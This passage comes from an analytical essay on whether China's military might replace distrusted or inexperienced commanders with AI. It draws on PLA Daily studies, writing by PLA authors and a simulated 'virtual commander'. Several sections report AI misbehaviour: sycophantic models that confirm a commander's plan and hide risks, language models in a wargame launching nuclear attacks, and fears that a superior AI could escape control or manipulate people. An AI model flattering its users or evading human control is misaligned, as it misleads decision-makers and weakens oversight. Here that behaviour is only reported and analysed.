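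Software could still help with parts of the task. Each headquarters usually turns the order it receives into more detailed orders for its subordinates, and the purpose can be lost in the process. A shared system could show a battalion commander the original order next to his own. It could also compare his plan with the wider one and warn him if he is about to use ammunition his superiors have set aside for the next day. He could ask the system questions in private, without admitting to a superior that he hasn't understood.

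A machine can only work from what the superior has put into it, and political leaders sometimes keep an order vague because they haven't decided how far to go. An order to "control" the waters around an island might or might not allow ships to fire on a foreign tanker that refuses to stop. A program that fills the gap with a plausible answer may be more dangerous than an officer who notices the gap and calls Beijing, especially if the program's answer looks like official policy. It is therefore hard for a machine to replace an officer's understanding of intent unless the leadership first makes that intent much more explicit.

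This failing could be connected to loyalty, because an officer who dislikes an order can pretend to have misunderstood it, and Beijing may mistake this for incompetence. A system that records which orders he opened, what he asked and what answers he received would make the pretense harder. This use for supervision is an inference from how such a system might work, and nothing in the PLA Daily sentence suggests it.

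The Party uses other language for officers who don't grasp the leadership's political aims. According to an article in a newspaper published by the National Bureau of Statistics of China (2026), Xi said during a July 2023 inspection of the Western Theater Command's air force that senior Party committees must improve their political judgment, comprehension (政治领悟力) and execution. The remedy, according to the article, is political training and closer checks on how the committees make decisions.

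### The remedies in Chinese texts

Most of the remedies Blasko documents for the five incapables are training. In 2016 the army said a series of 17 large exercises was meant to address them. In the summer of 2018 every service trained its senior officers on the problem. The army trained commanders and staff from its theater headquarters and all 13 group armies for six and a half days, and the Rocket Force brought together more than 200 generals and other officers. In its headline on the army course, Xinhua wrote of building the "strongest brains" (最强大脑) in command posts, meaning the commanders and staff on the course.

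The PLA also changed how officers train and qualify for their posts. The northern theater command started a three-year program in which staff had to pass tests before receiving job certification, and some brigades began issuing certificates to battalion commanders. PLA Daily reported in January 2020 that one brigade had sent 20 future staff officers to Zhurihe, a large training base in Inner Mongolia, where they took part in a mock battle both as students and as exercise controllers.

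Staff reform gave the new combined-arms battalions staff officers to help the commander, but many commanders didn't know how to use them and kept trying to run a "one-man show" (独角戏). This problem is almost the reverse of the 2015 complaint about commanders who are lost without a staff. It also suggests that giving a battalion a decision-support system may achieve little until its commander learns what to use it for.

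Several of these remedies gave officers more discretion, which suggests that the leadership was not set on removing it. The commander of a destroyer flotilla argued in 2018 for gradually letting ship captains command without the senior "instructor captains" who sail with them. Some brigades let battalion staff direct certain battlefield tasks. In January 2019 the CMC issued guidance that officers who make honest mistakes while taking the initiative should not lose promotions over them.

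At least one article Blasko cites does present technology as a remedy. In December 2018 an officer at the National Defense University wrote in PLA Daily under a headline about using big data to make up for management shortfalls (用大数据补齐管理短板). He was writing about shortfalls in the logistics management system, and claiming that data can help the army run better is quite different from proposing AI as the cure for commanders who can't command. PLA Daily reported that in 2018 Xi blamed the persistence of the two inabilities on the management of leaders, the joint command system, the structure of the force and the slow pace of policy reform. A government would normally address such faults by reorganizing.

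Since the purges, the leadership has emphasized politics even more. In April 2026 Xi opened a course for senior officers at the National Defense University by calling for deeper "political rectification" (Xinhua, *Xi stresses deepening political rectification at training session for military officials*, 2026). The Takshashila Institution's *The Corps Talk Ideology*, an Indian analysis of the event, summarizes his main argument as a claim that the PLA draws its strength from commitment to the Party and not from technology or organization alone. The newspaper article on Party committees treats loyal people as the remedy for disloyal ones, with a heading about keeping the gun in the hands of people loyal to the Party (对党忠诚可靠的人).

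*The People's Liberation Army* (2026), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), finds that Xi and the Party openly criticize poor leadership and training, but that Xi sees these as symptoms of weak political education and prescribes more of it. ASPI expects this to produce an army that can't give its leaders frank advice. If so, political education meant to ensure loyalty could make the five incapables worse, and a leadership that then turned to software would be compensating for a shortage of capable commanders that it had helped to create.

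### AI as a substitute for experience

The PLA's other standing complaint is that it has not fought a war since 1979. Its newspapers call the resulting habits the "peace disease" (和平病), a term from the late 1980s that Jones and colleagues used as their title in November 2026. Zhang Youxia, the general Xi removed this year, said in 2009 that the gap in combat experience with foreign militaries was "growing day by day". Foreign analysts, including Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, have suggested that AI might make up for this inexperience.

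Software could help make up for commanders' lack of experience by training or advising them. A commander can fight many more battles in a simulator than the army can stage in the field, and losing them does little harm. But an army without recent wars has to train its software on exercises, simulations and other countries' wars, and units may have arranged some of those exercises to please superiors. The PLA can also gain practice without software. Tirk (2026), in *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars*, argues that it treats its operations around Taiwan as a chance to "use the enemy to train the troops" (拿敌练兵) and prepare commanders for complex joint operations. Tirk expects the purges to hamper the high command much more than ordinary units. The shortage of experience may therefore be worst among senior commanders, who make the decisions a ruler would be most careful about giving to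 a machine.

In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania, then a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, gave an early and influential account of what the PLA wanted from AI. Drawing on Chinese-language sources, she listed decision support for commanders, war-gaming, simulation and training among its main interests. She also reported that some PLA thinkers expected a battlefield "singularity", when combat would become too fast for human minds to follow. Their argument applies to all human commanders, including an American general with years of combat experience, so better training for PLA officers would not remove the reason for automation.

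Kania then inferred, tentatively, that the PLA "could prove less adverse" to taking humans out of the loop to gain an advantage. In the same sentence, she said it recognized the importance of people and machines working together and was probably concerned about keeping the systems under control, which is close to the reluctance thesis. She added that the PLA seemed to have no official AI strategy at the time and that technical and command officers probably disagreed.

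Doubts about officers' competence and loyalty could both have been motives for Xi's 2017 call for faster intelligentization, because the complaints predate it. The two inabilities and the five incapables, which concern competence, were already in use by then, and the three whethers, which concern loyalty, date from 2014. But the PLA also had a motive that didn't depend on doubts about its officers. Kania describes the PLA as closely studying American military AI and fearing that it would fall a generation behind.

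## What PLA newspapers and journals say about who decides

PLA Daily, which spelled out the "five incapables" in 2015, also carries much of the PLA's public discussion of AI and command. Because the CMC controls the newspaper, its articles show what the leadership lets officers read about how much of their work machines should do, though not what Xi privately intends. But an army that planned to hand decisions to software would eventually have to explain this to the officers who would use it, and its own newspaper would be an obvious place to start.

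The largest study of this writing is by Lim, who teaches international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan. He collected more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and selected about 57,000 about AI, command or Party control. He searched their full text for combinations of Chinese keywords and nearby phrases. He counted an article as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a person and not a machine. Typical phrases were "the commander decides" and "human-in-the-loop", which means the machine must wait for a person's approval.

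Lim found 45 such articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025. In these articles, AI sorts information and drafts and compares options, and the commander chooses. PLA Daily was already publishing this view in 2018, five years before the current purges began, so it did not adopt the view to calm officers frightened by the purges. Lim concludes from this consistency that the substitution thesis has almost no support in the newspaper. He was responding to *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), an essay by Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul.

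### How much the message has grown

The number of affirmations more than tripled, but PLA Daily was also writing much more about AI.

| PLA Daily articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6-fold |
| Affirm the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4-fold |
| Affirmations as a share of AI articles | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3-fold |

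If the share had stayed at 4.7 percent, there would have been about 117 affirmations in 2025. Growth in AI coverage therefore accounts for 72 of the 108 additional articles, or two-thirds.

Many articles about AI concern drones, logistics or training, where the question of who decides may never come up. Articles that link AI to command are a fairer comparison, and Lim reports that their number roughly tripled. Affirmations of the commander's authority grew only slightly faster, and the difference may be no more than rounding. The share of articles on AI and command that affirm this authority is therefore about the same as in 2018. If the leadership had been preparing officers to give up decisions, that share would probably have fallen.

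The keyword method can count irrelevant articles and miss relevant ones. An article about the Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons might contain "human-in-the-loop" without discussing the PLA, while an author who takes the commander's authority for granted may never mention it. Lim says his numbers measure how often the newspaper frames an issue in certain ways and don't amount to a close reading of each article.

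Lim also counted the reasons authors give for keeping a human in command. Operational language, about commanders, battlefields and the chain of command, appears well over 20 times as often as the language of Party control. This seems to count against the reluctance thesis, which says that the Party keeps people in charge to protect its own control, though part of the ratio comes from the subject, since any article about command will mention commanders and battlefields. Lim adds that an operational argument can serve a political purpose, because officers who defend the commander's role also protect their profession from interference by algorithms or politicians.

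The newspaper's main operational argument is that only a human commander can bear the responsibility for war. This argument may be more political than it looks, because the Party can't punish a program as it can a general. A leadership that wants someone to answer for every decision has good reason to keep a commander in place, although by Lim's count this reason seldom appears in the newspaper.

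### What an official newspaper could print

An obvious objection to Lim is that PLA Daily could never print that Xi wants machines because he distrusts his generals, even if it were true. Lim accepts that the newspaper prints nothing without authorization, so he treats its articles as evidence of what the institution has committed itself to, not of what its officers believe.

The censorship argument is strong for loyalty but weaker for competence, because the newspaper has for years criticized commanders for misjudging situations and mishandling surprises. An author who proposed letting software make some of those commanders' decisions would go only slightly beyond what the newspaper already prints. If few authors propose this, censorship of political distrust is not the whole explanation.

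Lim suggests that if AI is replacing weakened commanders, Xi is imposing this on the PLA against the position stated in its newspaper. But Xi controls the newspaper through the CMC and could change its line on human command if he disliked it. He may agree with it, or he may not care what the theory pages contain. He may also be happy for officers to believe something untrue, but they would then learn from every such article that the final decision is theirs, and they could quote it back when a system overruled them.

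The continued affirmations are therefore modest evidence against a plan to take decisions away from commanders. They are not evidence against decision-support systems, which the same articles recommend, or of a lack of enthusiasm for AI. In April 2026 a PLA Daily commentary called on the PLA to integrate AI faster after the US-Israeli campaign against Iran (reported in Liu 2026, *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*).

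### Predictions that AI will outperform commanders

A smaller study, based on reading articles rather than searching for keywords, found bolder ideas. For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi 2025), a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force read all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023. Of these, 132 mentioned intelligentization. The use of AI discussed most often was military decision-making, with 40 articles, compared with 27 for unmanned weapons.

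Most writers wanted faster and better-informed commanders, but some expected AI's role to grow in three phases. First, a commander would ask a language model about past wars that resembled his own. Next, the model would use his guidance to write the reconnaissance plan, the firing plan or the whole operational plan. In the last phase, AI would take part in everything from planning to combat and would dominate battlefield decisions.

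One argument for expecting the third phase was that AI had scored higher than 90 percent of candidates on the American bar exam, and so had a good chance of surpassing most commanders. This was a poor analogy, because an enemy feeds commanders false information and exam candidates don't face that problem. A better argument was based on AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned by playing against itself and beat AlphaGo, an earlier program that had learned from human games. AI might likewise discover ways of fighting that no human has tried and that only another AI could defeat, in which case a commander who insisted on making the decisions himself would be a liability.

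These passages come closer to substitution than anything Lim describes. The two studies are compatible, because Lim counted statements about authority, and a forecast that AI will one day dominate decisions does not give it authority now. But it is easy to read too much into his finding of almost no support, since at least some writers have said in PLA Daily that machines could become better commanders than most human commanders.

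These articles help with the question of censorship, since the editors evidently tolerate the idea that more competent AI could replace commanders. The reason given, as in the articles Kania read, is that machines may outperform humans in general, not that officers are disloyal.

Other authors that year disagreed with the forecast. Some wrote that current AI could not completely replace people, and others that humans would rule the battlefield until the "singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI overtakes human intelligence. Takagi also found many warnings that unmanned weapons might act against their operators' intentions, and that operations might move faster than political leaders can decide, so that a crisis escalates when nobody wants it to. The reluctance thesis attributes the same fear to the Party. Takagi notes, though, that American authors list much the same dangers, so the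 fear is not unique to Leninist parties.

### Machines at the front, people in the rear

PLA authors who would let machines decide usually mean small decisions during combat. Iida (2020), *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト*, a study for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, reported that Chinese authors expected commanders and AI to decide jointly, each making up for the other's weaknesses. Unmanned systems would do most of the fighting, and people would move from the front to the rear to set strategy and command campaigns.

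In *把握作战体系智能化演进特征*, a November 2026 PLA Daily article on how combat systems change as they become intelligentized, Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng explain how the machines at the front might receive their authority. Traditional command works like a tree, with reports going up to the center and orders coming back down, and everything depends on the center. The three writers think this is too slow. They propose doing the main work of command earlier, when someone writes the rules on whom a unit may engage, how far its authority extends and how it coordinates with others. The rules would then give decision-making power to huge numbers of "micro-decision centers" (微决策中心), which would sense, judge, decide and act by themselves.

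People would at first approve each step, then supervise and intervene when necessary, and might eventually be "out of the loop" (人在环外), taking no part in individual decisions. The commander would become a designer of rules and the "final adjudicator" (最终裁决者). It would be hard for him to be the final adjudicator from outside the loop, because he couldn't rule on a decision before it took effect. He could only judge it afterwards or change the rules for next time.

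The article also shows a weakness of counting keywords. It was published after the period Lim studied, but a similar article would probably have counted as affirming human authority, because it mentions humans in the loop and a human final adjudicator and calls for humanity to keep ultimate control. The tally of 153 affirmations would not show that such an article's central proposal is to distribute decisions among machines.

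This text has more in common with the substitution thesis than any other Chinese text discussed here. If the capital writes the rules and machines carry them out, the officers in between have no discretion over how central intent is applied on the battlefield. Suppose a rule allows drones to fire on any warship that switches on its targeting radar within 50 kilometers. A captain might have held his fire after noticing that the ship was sailing away, but under the rule the drones could fire without his approval.

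But Sheng and colleagues don't say who would write the rules. If the CMC's Joint Staff Department wrote them, brigade commanders would lose much of their discretion, which could strengthen Xi against his generals. If each theater command wrote its own, senior officers there would gain power, which they could use against Xi, because their judgment would be built into every drone in the region.

PLA writers attribute intelligentization to new technology, competition between countries and practical needs such as processing data faster than people can. They want distributed decisions because these are quick and because a network without a single center is harder to destroy. None of these reasons involves distrust of officers or the obedience of machines. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) also connects intelligentization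 with the PLA's ambition to match or exceed the US military by mid-century.

On the four questions from the first section, the article names no weakness in officers, offers AI as help, partly offers it as a replacement, and does not give loyalty or political control as the reason. The partial replacement concerns combat decisions at some later stage of development. The article warns against treating that stage as simply "unmanned", and says that the more the algorithms dominate, the more people have to constrain and supervise them.

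The safeguards that Sheng and colleagues propose would also keep able officers in demand. They want checkpoints for human review and a system that hands a case to a person whenever its confidence is low. Commanders would then see mostly the hardest cases. Sheng and colleagues accept this, and write that a more intelligent system requires more of people's understanding, ethics and handling of emergencies. An army would therefore still need commanders who can handle surprises, even if it bought the system because it lacked them.

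Two other PLA Daily articles from the same weeks are more conservative. *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性*, published on 5 November, warns that AI has hidden uncertainty in every link of the command chain rather than removing it. *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战*, from 3 December, calls human wisdom irreplaceable in wartime decisions because people understand complicated situations, make value judgments and bear the ultimate responsibility. The message about human command was the same as in 2018, even though most seats on the CMC were still empty.

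### A general on artificial general intelligence

The most searching Chinese text on the subject is *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025). PLA Daily published it on 21 January 2025, a year before Xi removed Zhang Youxia. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI on a par with human intelligence. Both authors belong to the Joint Operations College of the National Defense University, where the PLA trains its most senior commanders. Hu Xiaofeng was a major general and the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system, so he was well placed to know what software can do for a commander.

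Rong and Hu think AGI will change war more than tanks or digital networks did, and they reject the view that it merely improves existing weapons. But they have doubts about control, and ask whether an army can give AGI the authority to fire. Without that authority, AGI loses much of its power to deter an enemy, but granting it means that machines with no stake in human life will decide who lives. They don't resolve this dilemma, though they mention an experiment in which language models playing a wargame suddenly launched nuclear attacks, even from a neutral starting position.

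They also ask whether people could supervise a machine more intelligent than themselves, and they cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has said he knows of no case in which the less intelligent controlled the more intelligent. This is a serious problem for the substitution thesis, because the machine's appeal is its obedience, and a machine intelligent enough to replace a good general might not obey the ruler.

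Rong and Hu's second worry is that AGI will influence the people around it. Because it works through language, it could change what people believe, and someone with bad intentions could use it to control a country's will to fight. They cite the historian Yuval Noah Harari's remark that computers won't need to send killer robots, because they can get humans to pull the trigger. A party that fears disloyal officers might reasonably fear a machine that can talk to all of them, though Rong and Hu never mention officers' loyalty to the Party.

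They argue that ethical, political and decision-making questions can't be outsourced to AI, which has to stay under human control. One of their reasons is that people might misuse AI in a moment of passion, which sounds more like an argument for limiting the people. But it does show that they worry about human judgment as well as the machine's, and still prefer to leave the human in charge.

One article is limited evidence, and its translator found no visible follow-up in the PLA's discussion of AI, which moved on to practical matters such as buying systems and using the Chinese language model DeepSeek. But the article showed no sign of being a fringe view. A well-known general wrote it with a colleague for the CMC's newspaper, in a regular column on intelligentized warfare. They concluded that the prospect of very capable machines called for more oversight.

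### Obedience and loyalty

The Chinese writers Takagi read praise humanoid robots for having no bodily limits, being unaffected by emotions, tolerating dangerous places and working long hours without sleep. They praise unmanned weapons for being small and stealthy, going deep into enemy territory and saving manpower on China's long borders. If the strong form of the substitution thesis were right, one might expect them to praise machines for "absolute obedience" (绝对服从) or "loyalty" (忠诚), the qualities the Party demands of its soldiers.

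Freedom from emotion is the trait closest to obedience, since a robot without fear or pity won't run away or refuse to fire. But Takagi reports this as a point about performance under stress. Other authors see the same trait as a drawback and warn that a system without morality or empathy could get out of control and kill innocent people.

Neither Sheng and colleagues nor Rong and Hu present machines as more obedient or loyal than officers, and both warn that people may fail to control the machines. Two articles are weak evidence about Chinese military writing as a whole, which is enormous and includes political texts as well as theory. A direct test, which Lim does not report, would be to search a collection like Lim's for 绝对服从 ("absolute obedience") and 忠诚 ("loyalty") near words for AI and then read the results, since most would probably be about keeping soldiers loyal in an age of AI.

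An engineer who writes that a drone "absolutely obeys" its operator may mean only that the control link works. The passage would support the thesis if the engineer contrasted the drone with officers who don't obey.

### Software that flatters its commander

In June 2026 PLA Daily warned about AI sycophancy, a kind of obedience that commanders should not want (reported in Liu 2026, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*). A sycophantic model tends to give users the answer they prefer, even when it is plainly wrong. PLA Daily attributes this to how developers train models and to user feedback. If users rate answers more highly when the model agrees with them, training teaches it to agree.

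Suppose a commander has already decided to land on a particular beach and asks an AI system to assess the plan. A sycophantic model gives reasons in favor, plays down reports of mines and doesn't mention an alternative beach. The article describes this pattern in general terms, as a system that distorts assessments, ignores alternatives and confirms the user's existing choice. The article calls this a "severe threat", and far more dangerous in war than in daily life, because the PLA is bringing generative AI into command, intelligence and wargaming.

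This weakens one of the better arguments for substitution, which is that a machine has no career to protect and so lacks a frightened staff officer's motive for telling his commander what he wants to hear. A sycophantic model gives the same bad advice without that motive, and it may be more persuasive because the commander is likely to think of a computer as neutral.

Engineers can reduce the problem by rewarding accuracy during training, and commanders can ask for the best case against their own plans. Both remedies depend on someone in the organization wanting to hear bad news. The warning, as Liu reports it, concerns commanders and other users in general and, unsurprisingly, does not mention the most powerful user.

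### False reports and the machines that rely on them

Lim's main argument against substitution is that the purges that made Xi want a substitute for his officers would also corrupt the data that the substitute relies on. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear become afraid to report problems, so they report that their units are ready. These reports go into the databases that decision-support systems use. Even software that never flatters anyone would then reproduce the false picture and make it look precise.

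The damage depends on where a system gets its data. Software that plans operations needs readiness assessments, supply figures and personnel records, all of which come from people who may suffer for reporting problems. Software that recognizes ships in satellite images or tracks submarines relies mainly on sensors. If a missile brigade has 40 launchers of which 28 work, and its commander reports 36, a planning program may assign 36 targets, eight of which won't be hit. The false report doesn't affect the program that found the targets. Lim therefore expects the problem to be worst in systems meant to make up for weak commanders. If he is right, a regime that frightens its officers will get better results from AI that guides weapons than from AI that advises generals.

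Lim counted some 340 PLA Daily articles that link AI to training data, data quality or data governance, including nine in 2018, 77 in 2025 and 71 in the first half of 2026. Their share of AI coverage rose from about 0.9 percent in 2018 to 3.1 percent in 2025, a much steeper increase than for affirmations of the commander's authority. Authors warn, for instance, that a model trained on skewed data may aim at secondary targets. Takagi found similar concerns in 2023, including enemy deception and the shortage of labeled military data. Sam Bresnick's 2024 review of 59 Chinese journal articles also found defense experts describing technological obstacles to military AI.

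The newspaper also used the phrase "data fabrication" (数据造假) six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first six months of 2026. Other terms for false or concealed reporting appear in 50 to 70 articles a year. Yet among well over a hundred pieces that discuss AI and data integrity together, Lim found none that connects fear of the purges with the data that military AI will use. His searches, which used several combinations of terms, returned articles about fraud in civilian statistics, manipulation by an enemy or technical flaws in datasets.

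Lim's counts show the gap in the discussion, but not that the purges have made reporting worse. The jump in "data fabrication" is from a very small base and followed the CMC's disciplinary regulations of late 2025, which warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results", so editors may have just taken up the new theme. Units were also already staging their shortcomings for superiors by 2015, well before the current purges. An anti-corruption campaign might discourage some lies, if officers come to fear an inspection more than a bad report. Lim's mechanism is plausible, but he states its first step as a condition: if frightened officers report only good news, the systems will inherit the distortion.

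Software could also help expose false reports. A brigade that claims a thousand hours of driving practice should have used the fuel for it, and a program can compare the two figures for every brigade in the army overnight. This would work best where sensors or suppliers provide an independent record, and less well where the same officers enter both numbers. Distrust of its officers would then give Beijing a reason to buy AI to watch them rather than replace them.

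Lim offers two explanations for why the newspaper doesn't connect the purges to AI data. The weaker claim is that PLA officers may understand the problem perfectly well, but nobody can publish the connection because it would mean blaming the chairman's own campaign. The stronger claim is that the PLA as an institution hasn't recognized the problem. Lim thinks open sources can't settle which is true, and he bases his argument on the weaker claim.

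He believes that even knowledge that can't be published does harm, because an army can't debate or train against a problem it can't name in its own press. This seems to me the weakest step in his argument.

PLA officers can use classified reports and closed meetings to raise matters that no newspaper would print. The regulations of late 2025 show that the leadership is already acting against fabricated results, regardless of what PLA Daily leaves out about how such results affect AI.

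## The virtual commander at the PLA's Joint Operations College

Rong and Hu, who argued in PLA Daily that military decisions must stay under human control, belong to the same institution as the engineers behind China's best-known "AI commander". The engineers, at the National Defense University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang, designed software that commands an entire joint campaign, but only in a computer simulation. The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, made the software known abroad in June 2024. Chen reported in *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander* that it had "unprecedented supreme command authority" in large war games involving every branch of the PLA.

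The research paper behind the story is very probably *Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation* (Jia, Ming and Ge 2025), since the lead author, college and subject all match. Chen dates the paper to May 2024, but the journal, *Command Control and Simulation*, printed it in February 2025. Chinese journals often post accepted papers online months before printing them, which would explain the gap.

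Readers have some reason to check the newspaper's account against the paper. In January 2024 the South China Morning Post, citing another article in the same journal, reported that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models. Shares in Baidu, whose model the story named, fell 11.5 percent on the next trading day. According to Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* (2024), the journal article was vague and badly written, and its authors had no military AI and had run no experiment.

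The abstract by Jia and colleagues supports the core of Chen's story, a simulated joint-campaign commander that works without a human. But they claim only to have defined the commander's role, built a framework and designed the models, and they call the result a feasible solution. Chen describes a program that is "learning and growing fast" in virtual wars, which suggests a working system that has already fought many simulated battles. Neither the abstract nor the newspaper story reports test results, such as how often the program won or whether it made the decisions human generals would.

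### How it chooses a plan

In a simulated campaign, ships, aircraft and ground units move and fight by programmed rules, but they need new orders when the battle goes wrong. A human commander at a screen normally gives those orders. The virtual commander replaces him and has final authority over the whole simulated operation.

Jia and colleagues base the virtual commander's reasoning on a theory usually called naturalistic decision-making. The psychologist Gary Klein and others developed it from the 1980s by studying people such as fire commanders, who have to act fast on incomplete information. Klein found that experienced commanders usually recognize a situation as similar to one they have seen, recall what worked, imagine whether it would work again, and take the first plan that seems good enough. They seldom compare several options.

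The virtual commander works in much the same way, according to Casawi's *WORLD’S FIRST AI MILITARY COMMANDER DEVELOPED AND CONFINED IN A CHINESE LAB*, a longer, partly reworded version of Chen's story. It searches its memory for a similar case, quickly forms a workable plan from it, and learns from victories and defeats. Suppose an air strike closes the port where a simulated landing force planned to unload its fuel. The virtual commander would look for an earlier battle in which it lost a port, find that it had brought the fuel in over a beach, and order the same again, whereas a program built to find the best answer might compare every other port, route and timetable. The virtual commander's method is fast, but the plan can only be as good as the remembered case, and similar situations may differ in something important, such as the tide.

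The engineers also gave the program the default personality of a seasoned strategist who stays calm and doesn't act on impulse, which they can adjust if necessary. The newspaper story uses two famous Chinese generals, the risk-taking Peng Dehuai and the cautious Lin Biao, to illustrate how commanders differ. EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World’s 1st Virtual Military Commander*, a later retelling, turned this example into a claim that the program imitates the styles of various senior PLA commanders.

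Peng and Lin would both be odd models for an obedient machine. Mao dismissed Peng in 1959 for criticizing his economic policy, and Lin died in a plane crash in 1971 while fleeing China after what the Party called a coup plot. The personality traits in the published descriptions concern temperament and judgment, not loyalty.

Finally, the engineers limited the program's memory because human commanders also forget. When its store of knowledge is full, it discards some of the contents. If it discards the cases it has used least, it may lose its record of how it handled a rare disaster, the kind of event for which a commander would most need a precedent.

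### Why the engineers built it

In their abstract, Jia and colleagues give two reasons for the virtual commander, both about simulation software. The PLA's joint simulations lack a "command entity" that can make intelligent decisions, and experiments that run without people have been hard to put into wide use. A command entity is part of the program, so Jia and colleagues are not criticizing officers when they say it is missing.

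Casawi adds that senior commanders are too few and too busy to take part in large numbers of simulations. The story doesn't attribute this explanation to the engineers, though it fits what they wrote. The problem it describes is a shortage of generals' time, which any army might have, not a shortage of good generals.

That shortage matters because planners can't reliably compare plans after only a few games. Suppose a landing plan would succeed in 60 percent of battles. If generals have time to play it ten times, it will usually succeed between four and eight times, so the planners can't distinguish it from a plan that works half the time. If software plays it a thousand times, it will usually succeed between about 575 and 625 times, which is enough to tell the two plans apart.

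But those thousand battles show only how the plan works under the virtual commander. If a real general would retreat where the program attacks, the results, however precise, don't show how the plan would work under him. Planners can partly correct for this by adjusting the program's personality and repeating the test with a bolder or more cautious commander. But a staff that wants its plan to pass can also choose whichever personality makes the plan look best.

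The engineers come closest to criticizing commanders in a remark, quoted in the newspaper story, that people under great pressure and tight deadlines struggle to decide fully rationally. This applies to everyone, and the program copies the human shortcut instead of correcting it. On the four questions from the first section, the published descriptions identify no weakness specific to the PLA's officers. They present AI as an aid for testing plans and as a replacement only inside the simulation, and they don't mention loyalty or political control as a reason for building it.

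The purges have probably made experienced commanders harder to borrow for simulations, so the program may be more useful now than when Jia and colleagues designed it. But simulated battles are one of the few ways for generals in an inexperienced army to practice, and they learn nothing from a simulation when software takes their place.

### Command authority and Party control

Chen writes that China forbids AI to lead its armed forces and cites the principle that "the Party commands the gun", but he does not attribute either statement to the researchers. EurAsian Times attributes the principle to their paper. If PLA engineers had written that they kept their program in the laboratory because the Party must command the army, this would be direct Chinese evidence for the reluctance thesis. Coming from a journalist writing for foreign readers, the explanation shows only how an outsider understood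 the project.

The principle also doesn't settle whether a machine may command. Mao formulated it in 1938, when the question was whether the Party would control its generals or be controlled by them. A program that faithfully carried out the CMC's orders would be consistent with the principle, and a supporter of the substitution thesis could even cite it to defend such a program. Chen adds that only the CMC can mobilize the PLA. That rules out a machine that starts a war on its own, but not one that directs the fighting once the CMC has ordered it.

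According to the newspaper story, Jia and colleagues describe the post their program fills, that of the highest-level commander, as the only core decision-maker for the whole operation and the one who bears ultimate responsibility. This is simpler than a real PLA headquarters, where the commander shares authority with a political commissar and a Party committee. Neither the abstract nor the newspaper story mentions a simulated commissar or committee. If the design has neither, the simulated headquarters will probably reach decisions faster than a real one, and plans tested on it will look better than they are.

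The AI commander is confined to the laboratory because it was built as part of a simulator and acts by giving orders to simulated units, much as a chess program is confined to chess. Chen's headline describes it as caged, which suggests that it might otherwise get out, but to use it in a war, engineers would have to connect it to the networks that carry real orders and make it cope with reports that are late, incomplete or false. Its confinement is not evidence that the PLA considered letting it command troops and decided against it.

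### A prototype general or part of a simulator

The argument for seeing the program as a prototype is that it already does the central part of a general's work. It detects that a battle is going badly, makes a new plan and issues orders without asking anyone. Simulations could also help build a successor. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* predicts that AI-enabled simulations will train troops who lack combat experience and supply training data for an eventual "command brain", although it describes AI-enabled battlefield command as a distant prospect. A thousand simulated landings would provide more records of what a commander saw, what he ordered and what happened next than China's real wars could.

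The strongest evidence against this reading comes from the United States. *Commander Behavior and Course of Action Selection in JWARS* (Vakas, Prince and colleagues, 2001) described a very similar design for the Joint Warfare System, an American simulation. One model assessed the situation and chose a course of action, and another biased the choices to reflect a commander's leadership style. American researchers have also used Klein's account of decision-making to model senior commanders. This work casts doubt on Chen's "world's first" claim and on the story's contrast with the United States, where it says AI serves only as a commander's "virtual staff". More importantly for the substitution thesis, engineers in a democracy built a simulated commander for ordinary reasons of simulation design, so building one is not a sign that a regime distrusts its generals.

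The memory limit also fits a simulator better than a replacement for generals. Forgetfulness would help engineers test how a plan would fare under a human general, but they would have no reason to build it into a machine meant to replace one. The limit makes the program more like a human without giving any human a say in its decisions, so it is not a safeguard that keeps people in command. Engineers could also remove it later, probably without much work.

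The evidence therefore suggests that the virtual commander is a simulator component meant mainly for testing plans rather than training officers. The PLA could still reuse parts of it in a system that advises or replaces commanders, but Jia and colleagues are not reported to have proposed this.

### Later systems and language models

Since 2025, Chinese researchers have increasingly turned to large language models, which can read orders and reports and explain plans in ordinary language. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Decision technology based on large language model for wargame*, apply them to decisions in wargames. Zhang, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Command-agent*, use them for simulated warfare and command decisions. Other engineers want language models to convert written battle scenarios into data that a simulator can use, which is slow to do by hand.

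Intelligent wargames are now common enough in China to have a design standard. The Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC), a professional society, published *Requirements for the design of an intelligent wargame system* on 27 November 2025, and it took effect the same day. The standard suggests that the field of simulation is maturing, but it is not evidence that AI has begun to command real units.

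Some of the work aims at real command. *Aiwu Large Model+*, by Cui, Gao and colleagues, describes a system from a university of the People's Armed Police, the paramilitary force that handles riots and terrorism and answers to the CMC. The argument for obedient machines is strongest for such a force, but Cui and colleagues present the model as a tool to support user interaction, task planning and decisions. In their tests, it handled several kinds of input well and did well at understanding military terms for specific tasks. They also extend it to coordinating crewed and uncrewed platforms, which brings it closer to replacing people, though they justify this as a way to improve command, not as a response to doubts about the reliability of the police.

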